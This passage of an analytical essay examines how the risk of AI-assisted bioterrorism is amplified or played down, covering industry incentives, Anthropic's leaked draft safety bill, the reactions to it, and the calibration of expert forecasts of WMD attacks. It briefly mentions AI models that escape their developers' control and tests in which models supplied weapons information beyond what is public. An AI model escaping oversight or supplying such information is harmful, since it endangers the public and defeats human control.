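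He compared the warnings with those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax, but did not dispute any particular study. He said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. He also claimed that his administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things. That claim is hard to reconcile with calling the warnings a hoax, because it implies that there was something to stop.

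Trump's tone soon changed. On 4 October, he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, the Washington Examiner reported. Reuters reported that in early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

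By November he was treating AI as a real but manageable danger, a stronger claim about risk than he had made in September. His opposition to strict rules had changed much less. A politician can accept a warning and still do little about it, so speeches are a poor guide to how much protection people will get. Politicians can also act on a risk they later dismiss. In May 2025, Trump ordered his officials to revise the rules for screening DNA orders, more than a year before he called AI danger a hoax.

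### Does playing down leave fewer traces?

Kasperson and colleagues opened their 1988 paper by asking why relatively minor risks often cause strong public concern. In a later essay, "Hidden Hazards", two of them, Jeanne and Roger Kasperson, asked the opposite question of why some dangers grow unnoticed until they do serious harm. Part of their answer was that people overlook a danger when seeing it would mean questioning something they value. This fits Trump's September posts, in which he treated calls for limits on AI as a gift to China.

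This explanation fits the Soviet programme less well, because the Soviet government deliberately hid the programme. Kasperson and Kasperson (1996) made the broader point in *The Social Amplification and Attenuation of Risk* that the way institutions handle a risk strongly shapes how people respond to it. That covers both ideology and secrecy, but it doesn't help determine which to look for in a given case.

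Attenuation is harder to see than amplification when it happens through silence or inaction rather than public statements. ITIF's argument and Trump's posts are as easy to find as any frightening headline, and anyone can compare them with the evidence that ITIF and Trump dismiss. When no committee holds a hearing, or a company keeps a test result to itself, there is no public statement to compare with the evidence. Officials let the deadline for new DNA-screening rules pass without anyone having to state that the danger was small.

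Collections of past cases are also least likely to include the most neglected hazards, because a hazard has to attract some notice before anyone can record it. *Social amplification of risk*, a study of media coverage and public reactions, found that the amount of amplification was systematically related to the characteristics of each hazard. It used a database of 128 hazard events, mostly from the previous ten years, which has the same limitation.

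The famous cases also create a bias in the other direction. People know about the Soviet programme and Aum Shinrikyo because both eventually came to light. Many other warnings presumably faded because they had little basis, and historians seldom write about those. Anyone who judges from the famous cases will conclude that neglected warnings usually turn out to be right. A fairer test would start with a complete set of warnings, such as every safety result that companies gave the government in a particular year, and check whether legislators heard of each one and whether it proved correct. Much of the record needed for such a test is still secret.

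## Who gains from louder or quieter claims?

In September 2026 the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen published a review of terrorists' failed weapons programmes. Much of it was about hype, especially the Bush administration's claims about Iraq, but he ended by taking the new warnings about AI seriously. They felt to him like "a dystopian reality rather than politicized hype" because they came from leaders of the AI industry, not politicians.

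Other writers draw the opposite conclusion from the same fact. *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (Richard Seymour, Jacobin, 2026) argues that when AI insiders say their products could wipe out humanity, they mean that their work is supremely important and needs unprecedented investment. On this view, a warning from the industry deserves less trust than one from almost anyone else.

For both arguments, it helps to ask whether the speaker would lose something if people believed the claim. A tobacco company that admits cigarettes cause cancer will lose customers, so its admission is strong evidence, while its assurance that cigarettes are safe is very weak evidence. This test is harder to apply to AI executives, because their warnings could either cost or make them money.

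Bergen's contrast between industry and politicians is also less sharp than it looks. Scientists and weapons specialists such as Joshua Lederberg and Bill Patrick first raised the alarm in the 1990s, and politicians took it up from them. Industry was involved too, since the expert who told President Clinton in 1998 that the country lacked vaccines was a vice president of a vaccine company. He was right about the shortage, and his company might have profited from ending it.

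### AI companies

A frightening warning about a product can also advertise it. Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, writes in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, "If AI can wipe out civilization, it can surely handle some work emails". He thinks such warnings work as advertising for AI companies whether or not the executives intend it, and accepts that the risks may be real.

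Serazio and Seymour write about human extinction, so their argument needs some adjustment for weapons. Few customers want software that could help a terrorist, but a drug company may well want software that knows more than most virologists. A test score that alarms a senator could therefore also help sell the software.

Warnings also carry risks for the companies. They invite regulation, and a company that has publicly described a danger will find it hard to argue in court that the danger was unforeseeable. That matters more now that AI companies face lawsuits over losing control of their systems. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covers these lawsuits in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. The same issue reports that Anthropic's share sale on 19 November raised more than $81 billion, the most in history,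 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Years of warnings had not frightened investors away, but without an identical company that kept quiet for comparison, nobody can tell whether the warnings helped.

The blogger Scott Alexander gives the best reply to the marketing argument in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He points out that Dario Amodei was debating in 2013 whether superintelligent AI might destroy humanity, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and when Amodei did not work in technology. Experts without a company to promote are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly permanent. Some people have also risked money to give warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although refusing could have cost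 him $2 million in shares.

Alexander's evidence refutes the idea that executives invented the danger to sell software, because Amodei believed in the danger before he had that motive. It doesn't rule out that a sincere person might still choose the wording, timing and proposed remedy that suit his company. The evidence also mostly concerns AI that escapes human control, and a researcher who fears extinction may have no opinion on whether a chatbot can help a beginner grow a virus.

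A more specific suspicion is that companies use warnings to obtain rules that hurt their rivals. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* that people who wanted caution about openly released models repeatedly cited biological weapons that year. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their leading models closed, so limits on open release would have burdened their competitors more than them. Anthropic had hired the contractor Gryphon Scientific to spend more than 150 hours testing its chatbot for dangerous biological information, but it declined to tell Matsakis more about what the testers found, so the public had to trust a company with a commercial interest in the findings.

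The suspicion is reasonable, but the argument about open models holds whether or not AI companies endorse it. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't take it back or stop them from removing its safeguards.

### A letter about another industry

Bergen's main example of industry candour is a statement about AI outperforming virologists, which he attributes to Demis Hassabis and Sam Altman. The words come from the June 2026 open letter on DNA screening. Both men signed the letter, which does not call for any rules on AI.

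The AI executives therefore risked little. If Congress did what they asked, other companies would have to check DNA orders and keep records. A successful screening law might also relieve pressure on AI companies, since a chatbot's advice matters less if nobody can order the DNA. The executives did take some risk, because a legislator who believes that AI outperforms virologists may regulate AI as well. Still, the letter is poor evidence for Bergen's view that industry leaders are speaking against their own interests.

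The DNA suppliers pass the test less easily than it first appears. Leaders of Twist Bioscience, Ansa Biotechnologies and ATUM asked the government to regulate their own industry. But according to the text that the Foundation for American Innovation published, many of the largest suppliers already screen orders voluntarily, as members of an industry consortium have done since 2009. A supplier that already pays for screening loses little from a mandate, and gains if cheaper competitors have to pay for it too. James Diggans of Twist, who signed the text, chairs the consortium's board.

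Open-model developers also had a reason to sign the letter. The head of policy at EleutherAI, a non-profit that releases open models, signed it alongside the chief executives of closed-model companies. Controls on DNA weaken the case for controls on models, and that would benefit EleutherAI even more than OpenAI.

None of these motives makes screening a bad idea. Nearly everyone who signed could support it without giving up much, which helps explain why such a broad group agreed. The most informative signature may be Sayash Kapoor's, because he has built a reputation on doubting claims about AI and gained nothing obvious by signing a text that called its trend "hard to dispute".

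### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This time the company was proposing rules for itself. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the main terms. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal court that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the models and report any imminent risk within 72 hours. AI companies could pay them if the payment did not depend on the result.

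Safety advocates were angry about Anthropic's draft bill, which they compared with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in July. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) sets out their case. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The draft would also require the court to consider how blocking a model might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that it did not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model in use.

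The draft would also override some state laws on advanced AI. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that in June the company had told Congress not to do this unless it passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic's critics did not think the company's draft was rigorous enough.

Hashim concluded that Anthropic's business interests had apparently outweighed its safety concerns. He added that Anthropic's draft bill improved on the FRONTIER Act in some respects, including security at AI companies and the risks of automated AI research. The two bills treated state laws in mostly the same way, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

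Anthony Cimino, who runs federal affairs at Anthropic, answered within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that congressional officials had wanted to see what the company's published proposals might look like as a bill, that the draft left out some things Anthropic hoped to see in law, and that its damage thresholds came from California law. He argued that the power to halt a model was substantial, so courts should guard against its abuse, but that the standard should not be so high that the government could never use that power. He promised to revise the wording on state laws.

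Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI policy, took the danger of abuse seriously but still thought the company had put its business first. He argued that courts can take their time weighing costs and benefits when the danger is an unsafe factory, but that when a model might cause irreversible harm, the government must be able to stop it first and argue afterwards.

In December Amodei responded in a long post, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 translated in full. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026), he admitted that the text overrode too much state law and that Anthropic should not have packaged it to look like a complete bill. He promised to support mandatory testing and giving evaluators the same kind of access as employees. He said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. He also said he had never read the draft, because it was not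 a serious attempt to pass a law.

That remark brought him new critics. 凤凰网's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) reports that the post drew nearly 1.9 million views, and that some readers accused him of promoting strict regulation to suppress open models that threaten Anthropic's business. Critics said in October that Anthropic's commercial interests made it want weak rules, and other critics said in December that they made it want strict ones. A company could want strict rules for its rivals and lenient ones for itself, but evaluators who compete to be undemanding would be lenient to everyone. A large company has so many interests that almost any position on regulation will serve one of them.

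The cost test gives a mixed result here. Anthropic's draft would have imposed some real duties on Anthropic. But a company that expects models to become able to help kill millions of people should want the government to be able to stop a rival's model quickly, and the draft made that difficult. This is the best evidence that commercial interest affected the company's proposals. Hashim also mentions an innocent explanation. The executive branch had already targeted Anthropic, capriciously in his view, so the company had reason to want judges involved.

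If Anthropic was trying to capture its regulators, it had made little progress by December. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine *National Review*, that Amodei's latest proposals had been received coldly outside the company.

### Investors and open-model developers

People who would lose money from regulation gain from quieter claims. The claim that a downloaded model could help someone make a weapon is a direct argument against the business of any company that gives its models away. Investors in these companies also gain from quieter claims, as do investors in companies that keep their models closed and want to avoid the cost of testing.

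Some in the AI industry spend heavily on politics, and the industry's money supports both the louder and the quieter versions of the claim. Leading the Future, a group that supports candidates opposed to strict AI rules, has taken money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. OpenAI's chief executive, meanwhile, signed the DNA letter. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic has funded opposition to Leading the Future.

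The money shows what these investors want from Congress, but it is not evidence that they privately believe the danger to be greater than they say. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, says he isn't worried about AI destroying humanity, and he runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Alexander mentions the company alongside the opinion. But LeCun may believe he is right, as Amodei does, and anyone who excuses Amodei because he is sincere should treat LeCun the same way.

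Reassurance from developers of open models still does poorly on the cost test, because a developer who persuades Congress that these models are harmless loses nothing. The developers' best reply is that open release lets outsiders examine a model for themselves, whereas Anthropic's 2023 findings stayed private.

### Researchers, funders and contractors

Biosecurity researchers depend on grants, and frightening problems attract more grants than dull ones. In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, was funding AI fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. The money went through a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics feared that the fellows would focus Congress on catastrophic risks and on licensing rules that would suit the largest AI companies. That December,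 Politico reported that the foundation had given RAND more than $15 million that year for work on AI and biosecurity.

These reports established who was paying, which the public needed to know, but they did not establish that any fellow had made a claim stronger than the evidence allowed. RAND's record counts against the simplest suspicion, that the foundation had bought a conclusion. A month after the second report, RAND published its null result on chatbots, which is not the conclusion such a foundation would have wanted.

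However, funders can have influence without altering the results, because they choose the questions. If a foundation pays for twenty people who know about biological weapons and nobody who knows about hospital funding, Congress will hear more about biological weapons, even if all twenty are scrupulous. The fellowships' defenders can reply that congressional offices have few staff with technical training and would depend more on company lobbyists without outside money.

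Sceptics have professional interests too. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied tacit knowledge for years, told Matsakis that AI could not replace it. She may be right to value her own field, as experts naturally do. Matsakis also noticed that AI researchers who wrote about biological weapons rarely mentioned arguments like Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's. Specialists on both sides may simply give most weight to what they know best.

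Budgets give government agencies a reason to exaggerate threats, but some agencies resist. The obvious precedent is from the 1990s, when the health department, whose bioterrorism budget was rising steeply, told Congress's auditors that they had underestimated the threat. Intelligence agencies could also have gained from alarm, but they kept rating conventional weapons as the more likely threat.

Gryphon Scientific shows how hard it is to predict a contractor's conclusions from its interests. The firm could expect more work if alarm grew, and its director, Rocco Casagrande, told Matsakis that the chatbots' abilities concerned him. But the RAND and OpenAI trials, which Gryphon also worked on, produced null results.

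### Journalists, campaigners and legislators

Journalists need readers, and the clearest sign of this is the SlashGear story about "AI-Created Bioweapons", whose idea came from a company that tracks clicks. In September 2026 the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who feared that AI could kill everyone, made headlines around the world. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, pointed out that Coxon was 27 and had worked at Anthropic for four months. Bode thinks such stories distract the public from the collapse of ordinary regulation. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, warned that believing the alarm blindly would hide economic and social dangers.

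Both are journalists criticising their own trade, which gives the criticism some weight. But scepticism also attracts readers, and a headline that calls a panic "Completely Out Of Control" is itself loud. Reporters can fairly reply that a resignation over safety is news, especially since Coxon probably gave up shares worth millions of dollars. By the cost test, his warning deserves more attention than his employer's.

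*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that emphasising the most terrible danger would be a bad strategy for campaigners. The researchers tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the greatest potential to move people to act, while those about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers, most of whom work for campaigning or communications organisations, believe that the risk of extinction is real, but they recommend that campaigners talk to the public about more familiar harms.

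This is unusually direct evidence of an incentive leading people to make quieter claims, since believers in a catastrophic risk are advising one another to mention it less. They did not report a separate result for biological weapons, which are more concrete than extinction and might work better as a message. They could also defend their advice as ordinary good communication, since a campaigner can talk about jobs without denying other dangers.

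Legislators face much the same audience. Trippenbach and colleagues note that voters rank AI well below problems such as war and unemployment, and that industry-backed groups are spending to elect opponents of regulation. A member of Congress therefore has little to gain from dwelling on AI and viruses. This fits the December 2025 hearing, where Democrats soon turned to health insurance.

A shocking event changes politicians' incentives. In spring 1995, weeks after the Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein pushed to outlaw bomb recipes on the internet. She was responding to bombs that had killed people, and voters expected her to respond. Congress eventually banned the recipes in narrow circumstances, though Matsakis judges that the law was not very effective. In November 2023, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke of "AI-formulated bioweapons" that could endanger millions of lives,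 although no one had yet used one. The speech came two days after a presidential order on AI, when the administration had a policy to promote.

### The November statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a public statement against the company. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning about it. It also says the company has used "safety branding" to attract investors, weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its interests. More than a thousand people signed the statement within a week.

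The signatories have very different things to gain:

- Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and several leaders of PauseAI want companies to stop racing towards superintelligence.
- Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI to advance as fast as possible.
- Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, which distributes open models.
- Igor Babuschkin co-founded one of Anthropic's rivals, xAI, and now runs another AI company.
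- Mary Rasenberger heads the Authors Guild, whose members have objected to AI companies' use of their books.

They could all sign because the statement, which does not mention weapons, only reports what Anthropic warns about. Soares can sign because he thinks the warning is true and the company is ignoring it, while someone who considers the warning a sales pitch can sign because they think the company is exploiting it. The long list of names is evidence of widespread distrust of Anthropic, but not of agreement about the danger.

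At least four people, including the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the technology critic Tristan Harris, signed both this statement and the DNA letter that Amodei had signed in June. They evidently saw no contradiction in supporting a policy alongside an executive whose company they consider unsafe.

The dispute over Anthropic's lobbying is partly about motives. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the organisers' claim that Anthropic worked to weaken AI safety bills. Amodei remembers California's 2024 bill, SB 1047, differently. He says he thought the governor would almost certainly veto it unless a large AI company was at least neutral, so he wrote several alternative versions, drafted most of a letter proposing amendments, and phoned the governor. Both sides may be describing the same amendments, which weakened the bill and, in his view, made it more likely to become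 law.

### What a motive can prove

Suppose that everyone in this dispute has a motive, as seems to be the case. How much should that reduce our belief in what they say? Bayes's rule gives a fairly precise answer:

*new odds = old odds × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)*

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of one to four, and a disinterested expert would warn about a dangerous model 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. The expert's warning multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the listener's estimate to about 69%. But if the warning comes from a company that profits from sounding dangerous and would give it 90% of the time whether or not the model is dangerous, the estimate stays at 20%.

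If a company profits from warning about a risk, that motive can make its warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't show that the risk is imaginary or make it less likely than it was before the company spoke. Similarly, investors' financial interests can make their reassurance worthless as evidence without making the danger more likely.

The companies' record also suggests that their warnings have some value as evidence. OpenAI published a null result in 2024, which a company that wanted only to sound dangerous would not have done. Both OpenAI and Anthropic became more worried as their models' scores rose, which is what we would expect if their statements depended at least partly on their tests.

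Disclosure of funding, shareholdings and contracts helps listeners judge how readily a speaker would say the same thing if it were false, but not whether it is true. They can learn that from independent tests, which give them something to examine other than the speaker's character. Bergen cites one that supports his conclusion better than the executives' statements do. In July 2026 the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism reported that 15 of the 27 AI models it had questioned about weapons of mass destruction supplied information beyond what was publicly available. The test did not measure how much further a person would get with that information, but its result does not depend on trusting Altman or Hassabis.

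Evaluators also need to be free of the incentives that affect everyone else. Under the leaked draft, AI companies could have paid evaluators who had certified themselves, and an evaluator known for finding problems might soon have run out of clients. A regulator could avoid this by assigning evaluators to companies and paying the evaluators from a common fund.

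## How well calibrated are forecasts of rare attacks?

Someone who distrusts a forecaster's motives can check the forecaster's record. This works well for weather forecasters, who make predictions every day and learn the results the next day. People who forecast catastrophic attacks with biological weapons may work for an entire career without seeing one, so their records contain almost nothing to score.

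### Twenty quiet years

Suppose that one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.3% a year and another puts it at 1.5%. If the chance is the same every year and the years are independent, the probability of *n* years without a catastrophe is:

*(1 − yearly chance)ⁿ*

Over twenty years, the chance of no attack is about 94% by the first expert's estimate and 74% by the second's. Both experts expected a quiet period, although the second thinks the danger is five times as great. Twenty quiet years are only about 1.3 times as likely under the lower estimate of danger, so a listener who began with no preference between the two experts would now be 56% confident in the first. It would take about 190 quiet years to favour the first expert by ten to one, and the danger is very unlikely to stay constant for that long.

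A single catastrophe in those twenty years would tell the listener much more, favouring the higher figure by a factor of about four.

A long run of years without an attack is strong evidence against high estimates of the yearly risk, but it barely helps distinguish one small probability from another. If the yearly chance were 14%, twenty years without an attack would have a probability of only about 5%. The record therefore counts heavily against anyone who has been expecting an attack at any moment.

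Standard scoring methods don't solve this problem. The most common one, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. After a quiet year, the two experts score 0.000009 and 0.000225, while someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible beats them both with a perfect zero. If a catastrophe does happen, all three get close to the worst possible score.

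### Senator Lugar's experts

The best-documented older forecasts come from Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*. Richard Lugar, who then chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent questions to 132 specialists in weapons and national security, and 85 replied. They included William Cohen, the former defense secretary who had held up the bag of sugar on television. The survey asked about attacks anywhere in the world:

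| Event | Within 5 years: average (median) | Within 10 years: average (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Attack involving a nuclear explosion | 16.4% (10%) | 29.2% (20%) |
| Major biological terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 19.7% (10%) | 32.6% (20%) |
| Major chemical terrorist attack with "numerous fatalities" | 20.1% (15%) | 30.5% (15%) |
| Dirty bomb affecting a major portion of a city | 27.1% (25%) | 39.8% (40%) |

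Lugar added that the combined risk of at least one such attack was "as high as 50%" over five years and as much as 70% over ten.

Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) revisited Lugar's survey nearly two decades later in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. By their count, none of these attacks had happened, and they judged the experts to be poor predictors. They also could not work out how Lugar had arrived at the 50% and 70% figures.

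The experts were probably too pessimistic, but one quiet decade is limited evidence of that. Lugar's figure of 70% left a 30% chance of a quiet decade, while a sceptic's forecast of 5% would have made one only about three times as likely. As an illustration, Booker and colleagues updated the experts' average forecast of a nuclear attack within ten years to account for the quiet decade, and it fell only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

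They also treated the five-year averages as constant rates, and found a roughly even chance of no attack with each kind of weapon in fifteen years. They called this no better than flipping a coin. But an outcome is hardly evidence against a forecast that gave it an even chance. The case against the experts is stronger when we take the four weapons together. At the same rates, fifteen years without any such attack had only about an 8% chance, if the four risks were independent. However, that calculation extends the experts' five-year answers well beyond the period they were asked about.

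Four respondents gave a 100% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and they were wrong. Other answers may not have been estimates, since many respondents presumably wrote 50% to mean that they didn't know. About 12% of all answers fell between 50% and 59%, compared with about 4% in each of the neighbouring ranges.

Lugar's survey also asked how many countries would join the nuclear club. This question gets less attention but is a better test, because the answers can be compared with the actual number. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006, and no other country had joined by 2025. The experts were nearly right about the first five years, but their longer-range forecasts were far too high. This is clearer evidence of pessimism than the absence of attacks, although the spread of nuclear weapons among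 states is a different subject from terrorism.

Lugar had cautioned that the survey was "not meant to be a scientific poll". Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it, and most took its results at face value. An appendix to *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Baxter, Booker and Scouras, 2024) lists the documents. The Bellona Foundation, an environmental group, announced a "70 Percent Chance of a Nuclear Terrorist Act", although the 70% covered all four kinds of weapon. A blog post from the Homeland Security Digital Library described a 30 to 40 percent increase in the likelihood of an attack, although the experts had estimated the likelihood itself.

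### More likely than not, by 2013

In December 2008 the leaders of a commission created by Congress told the Senate that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was "more likely than not" somewhere in the world in the next five years, unless governments took urgent preventive action (Graham and Talent, 2008, *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman*). They defined such weapons as nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological. The commission's report set the deadline at the end of 2013.

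This forecast was better than "not if but when" because it had a deadline and a list of weapons, but it still had serious gaps. "More likely than not" could mean 51% or 90%, and five years without an attack would be much more surprising at 90%. The condition about preventive action meant the commission could credit prevention if no attack happened. The forecast also set no minimum for how much harm an attack had to do to count. In the same testimony, Graham and Talent reported that officials and outside experts thought no terrorist group could yet carry out a mass-casualty biological attack.

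Others soon narrowed the list of weapons. The Arms Control Association said the commission had predicted an attack with biological or nuclear weapons. In the Belfer Center's *Testimony to the House Armed Services Committee*, the witness asked how likely a "nuclear or biological attack" was, and answered with the commission's sentence about all weapons of mass destruction. The news page of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism lists a CNN headline that narrowed the list further, "Biological terror attack likely by 2013, panel says". An attack with one or two kinds of weapon cannot be more likely than an attack with any of four, so each version made a stronger claim than the original.

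The commission probably encouraged the confusion. It had focused on nuclear and biological weapons because they could kill the most people. In 2010 it repeated the forecast and added that the weapon was more likely to be biological.

### Does a chlorine bomb count?

No terrorist killed large numbers of people with a nuclear or biological weapon between 2005 and the end of 2013. By that standard, both forecasts rated the wrong outcome as more likely. Including chemical weapons makes the forecasts much harder to score.

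NTI's *Industrial Chemicals as Weapons* cites United Nations inspectors who counted at least ten chlorine attacks in Iraq up to 1 June 2007, which killed dozens of civilians. According to a CIA officer who hunted the bombers, the victims died from the blasts and not the gas. The attacks fell within the five years that Lugar's experts were asked about. If "numerous fatalities" includes people killed by the explosion, a major chemical attack arguably happened, and the experts' 20% estimate was too low. The estimate looks too high if the gas itself has to kill, which is evidently the view Booker and colleagues took.

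The chlorine bombs came too early to fulfil the commission's forecast, but if such attacks counted, the commission may have been predicting very little. Terrorists had carried out ten of them shortly before it began its work, so "more likely than not" would have been a cautious forecast that they would continue. The forecast was bold if it covered only mass killings, which were almost unprecedented. On the loosest reading, it came true in April 2013, when someone posted letters containing the poison ricin to President Obama and a senator, though nobody was hurt.

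The sarin attack on Ghouta, in Syria, killed hundreds of people in August 2013. Western governments blamed the Syrian army, so the attack was not terrorism in the usual sense. Someone worried about chemical weapons in general would still think the commission was closer to the truth than its critics.

### Forecasting epidemics in 2028

AI has made this old problem more urgent. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters about the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments.

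The median expert put the risk at 0.3%. The researchers then asked participants to suppose that AI could do various things, such as match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's test of practical laboratory questions. On that assumption, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

Twenty years without an attack provide little evidence for choosing between these two figures. The 1.5% also applies only to a world with very capable AI, so years before such AI existed provide no evidence about it.

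The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the study, later explained that "human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks. Scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19, which killed millions of people. If it came from a laboratory, the past twenty years included one such epidemic, and the record supports the higher figure. Because the definition includes accidents, anyone who quotes the 0.3% as the risk of bioterrorism overstates what the experts estimated.

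The forecasters were badly wrong on one prediction that could soon be checked. The median participant thought AI would not match the top team of virologists until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The institute thought AI had probably passed another of the study's thresholds, on long written questions about biological threats.

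A later survey suggests that forecasters did not adopt the 1.5% estimate. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues describe a panel of 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists that the institute assembled after o3 had passed the test. The panel's median forecast for 2028 was still 0.3%, even though the question now also included outbreaks that caused $1 trillion in damage. This was a different panel, and its members may have been less worried to begin with. People may also misjudge how much a piece of news would alarm them, because a test that seems formidable in advance can look less important once a machine has passed it and nothing terrible has followed.

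Forecasts in the second panel also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the panel put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

The second panel can also be scored, because its members had forecast the result of Active Site's laboratory trial. They put the success rate with AI about five times too high. Virologists did worst, with a median forecast of 40%, while the superforecasters' 16% was closest to the actual 5%. The groups were small and the differences between them uncertain, but knowing how to do laboratory work did not seem to help people predict how beginners would cope with it.

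Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would answer hard questions and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. A simple bias towards alarm or complacency would not produce both mistakes. Forecasters may have misunderstood how the two abilities are related, which would be more serious than a simple bias because every estimate of AI's effect on biological risk depends on that relationship.

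### GovAI's model

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses a model that splits the risk into parts and multiplies them, instead of asking for a single probability. Righetti works at GovAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and was also an author of the 2025 forecasting study. The model covers only the risk that an individual or a group of up to five people, acting without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation, will start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people.

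The model works through these steps:

1. Count the people in each of three groups: about 150,000 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, 20 million people with science degrees, and 200 million others.
2. Estimate what share of each group could make a virus, and how many would be caught or stopped.
3. Estimate what share would try in a given year.
4. Estimate the chance that an attack would grow into an epidemic, which Righetti puts at about one in five.
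5. Estimate how many people the epidemic would kill, with a central figure of 2.5 million.

Righetti compares the present with a future in which AI has passed two thresholds. AI would pass the first if a trial showed that it enabled an extra 10% of people with science degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and the second if it helped people write attack plans that a panel of experts considered satisfactory.

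| | Without such AI | With such AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out an attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| 90% range for that chance | 0.02% to 1.4% | 0.15% to 12.75% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

(These figures are medians from a simulation, so they do not multiply exactly.)

The number of capable people grows elevenfold, but the risk grows only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people are not biologists and Righetti assumes that they are much less likely to try. Righetti estimates that about three in ten million biologists try each year, compared with between one and three in a hundred million people in the other groups. In the model, AI doubles the rate for those other groups, since people are more likely to attempt something they think they can do.

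The model multiplies everything else by the small estimated probabilities that someone will attempt an attack, so if these are ten times too high, the final risk is too. They amount to a threat assessment, and they have less evidence behind them than any other part of the model, because there have been few past attempts and researchers cannot survey the people who might make one.

The estimates are so uncertain that the top of the range without capable AI is higher than the central estimate with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave similar central figures, 0.1% rising to 0.6%. Their agreement is reassuring about the arithmetic, but they had all read Righetti's reasoning before giving their own estimates. The resemblance to the 2025 study's 0.3% and 1.5% is also weaker confirmation than it looks, because Righetti worked on both the model and the study,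 and the two define the event differently.

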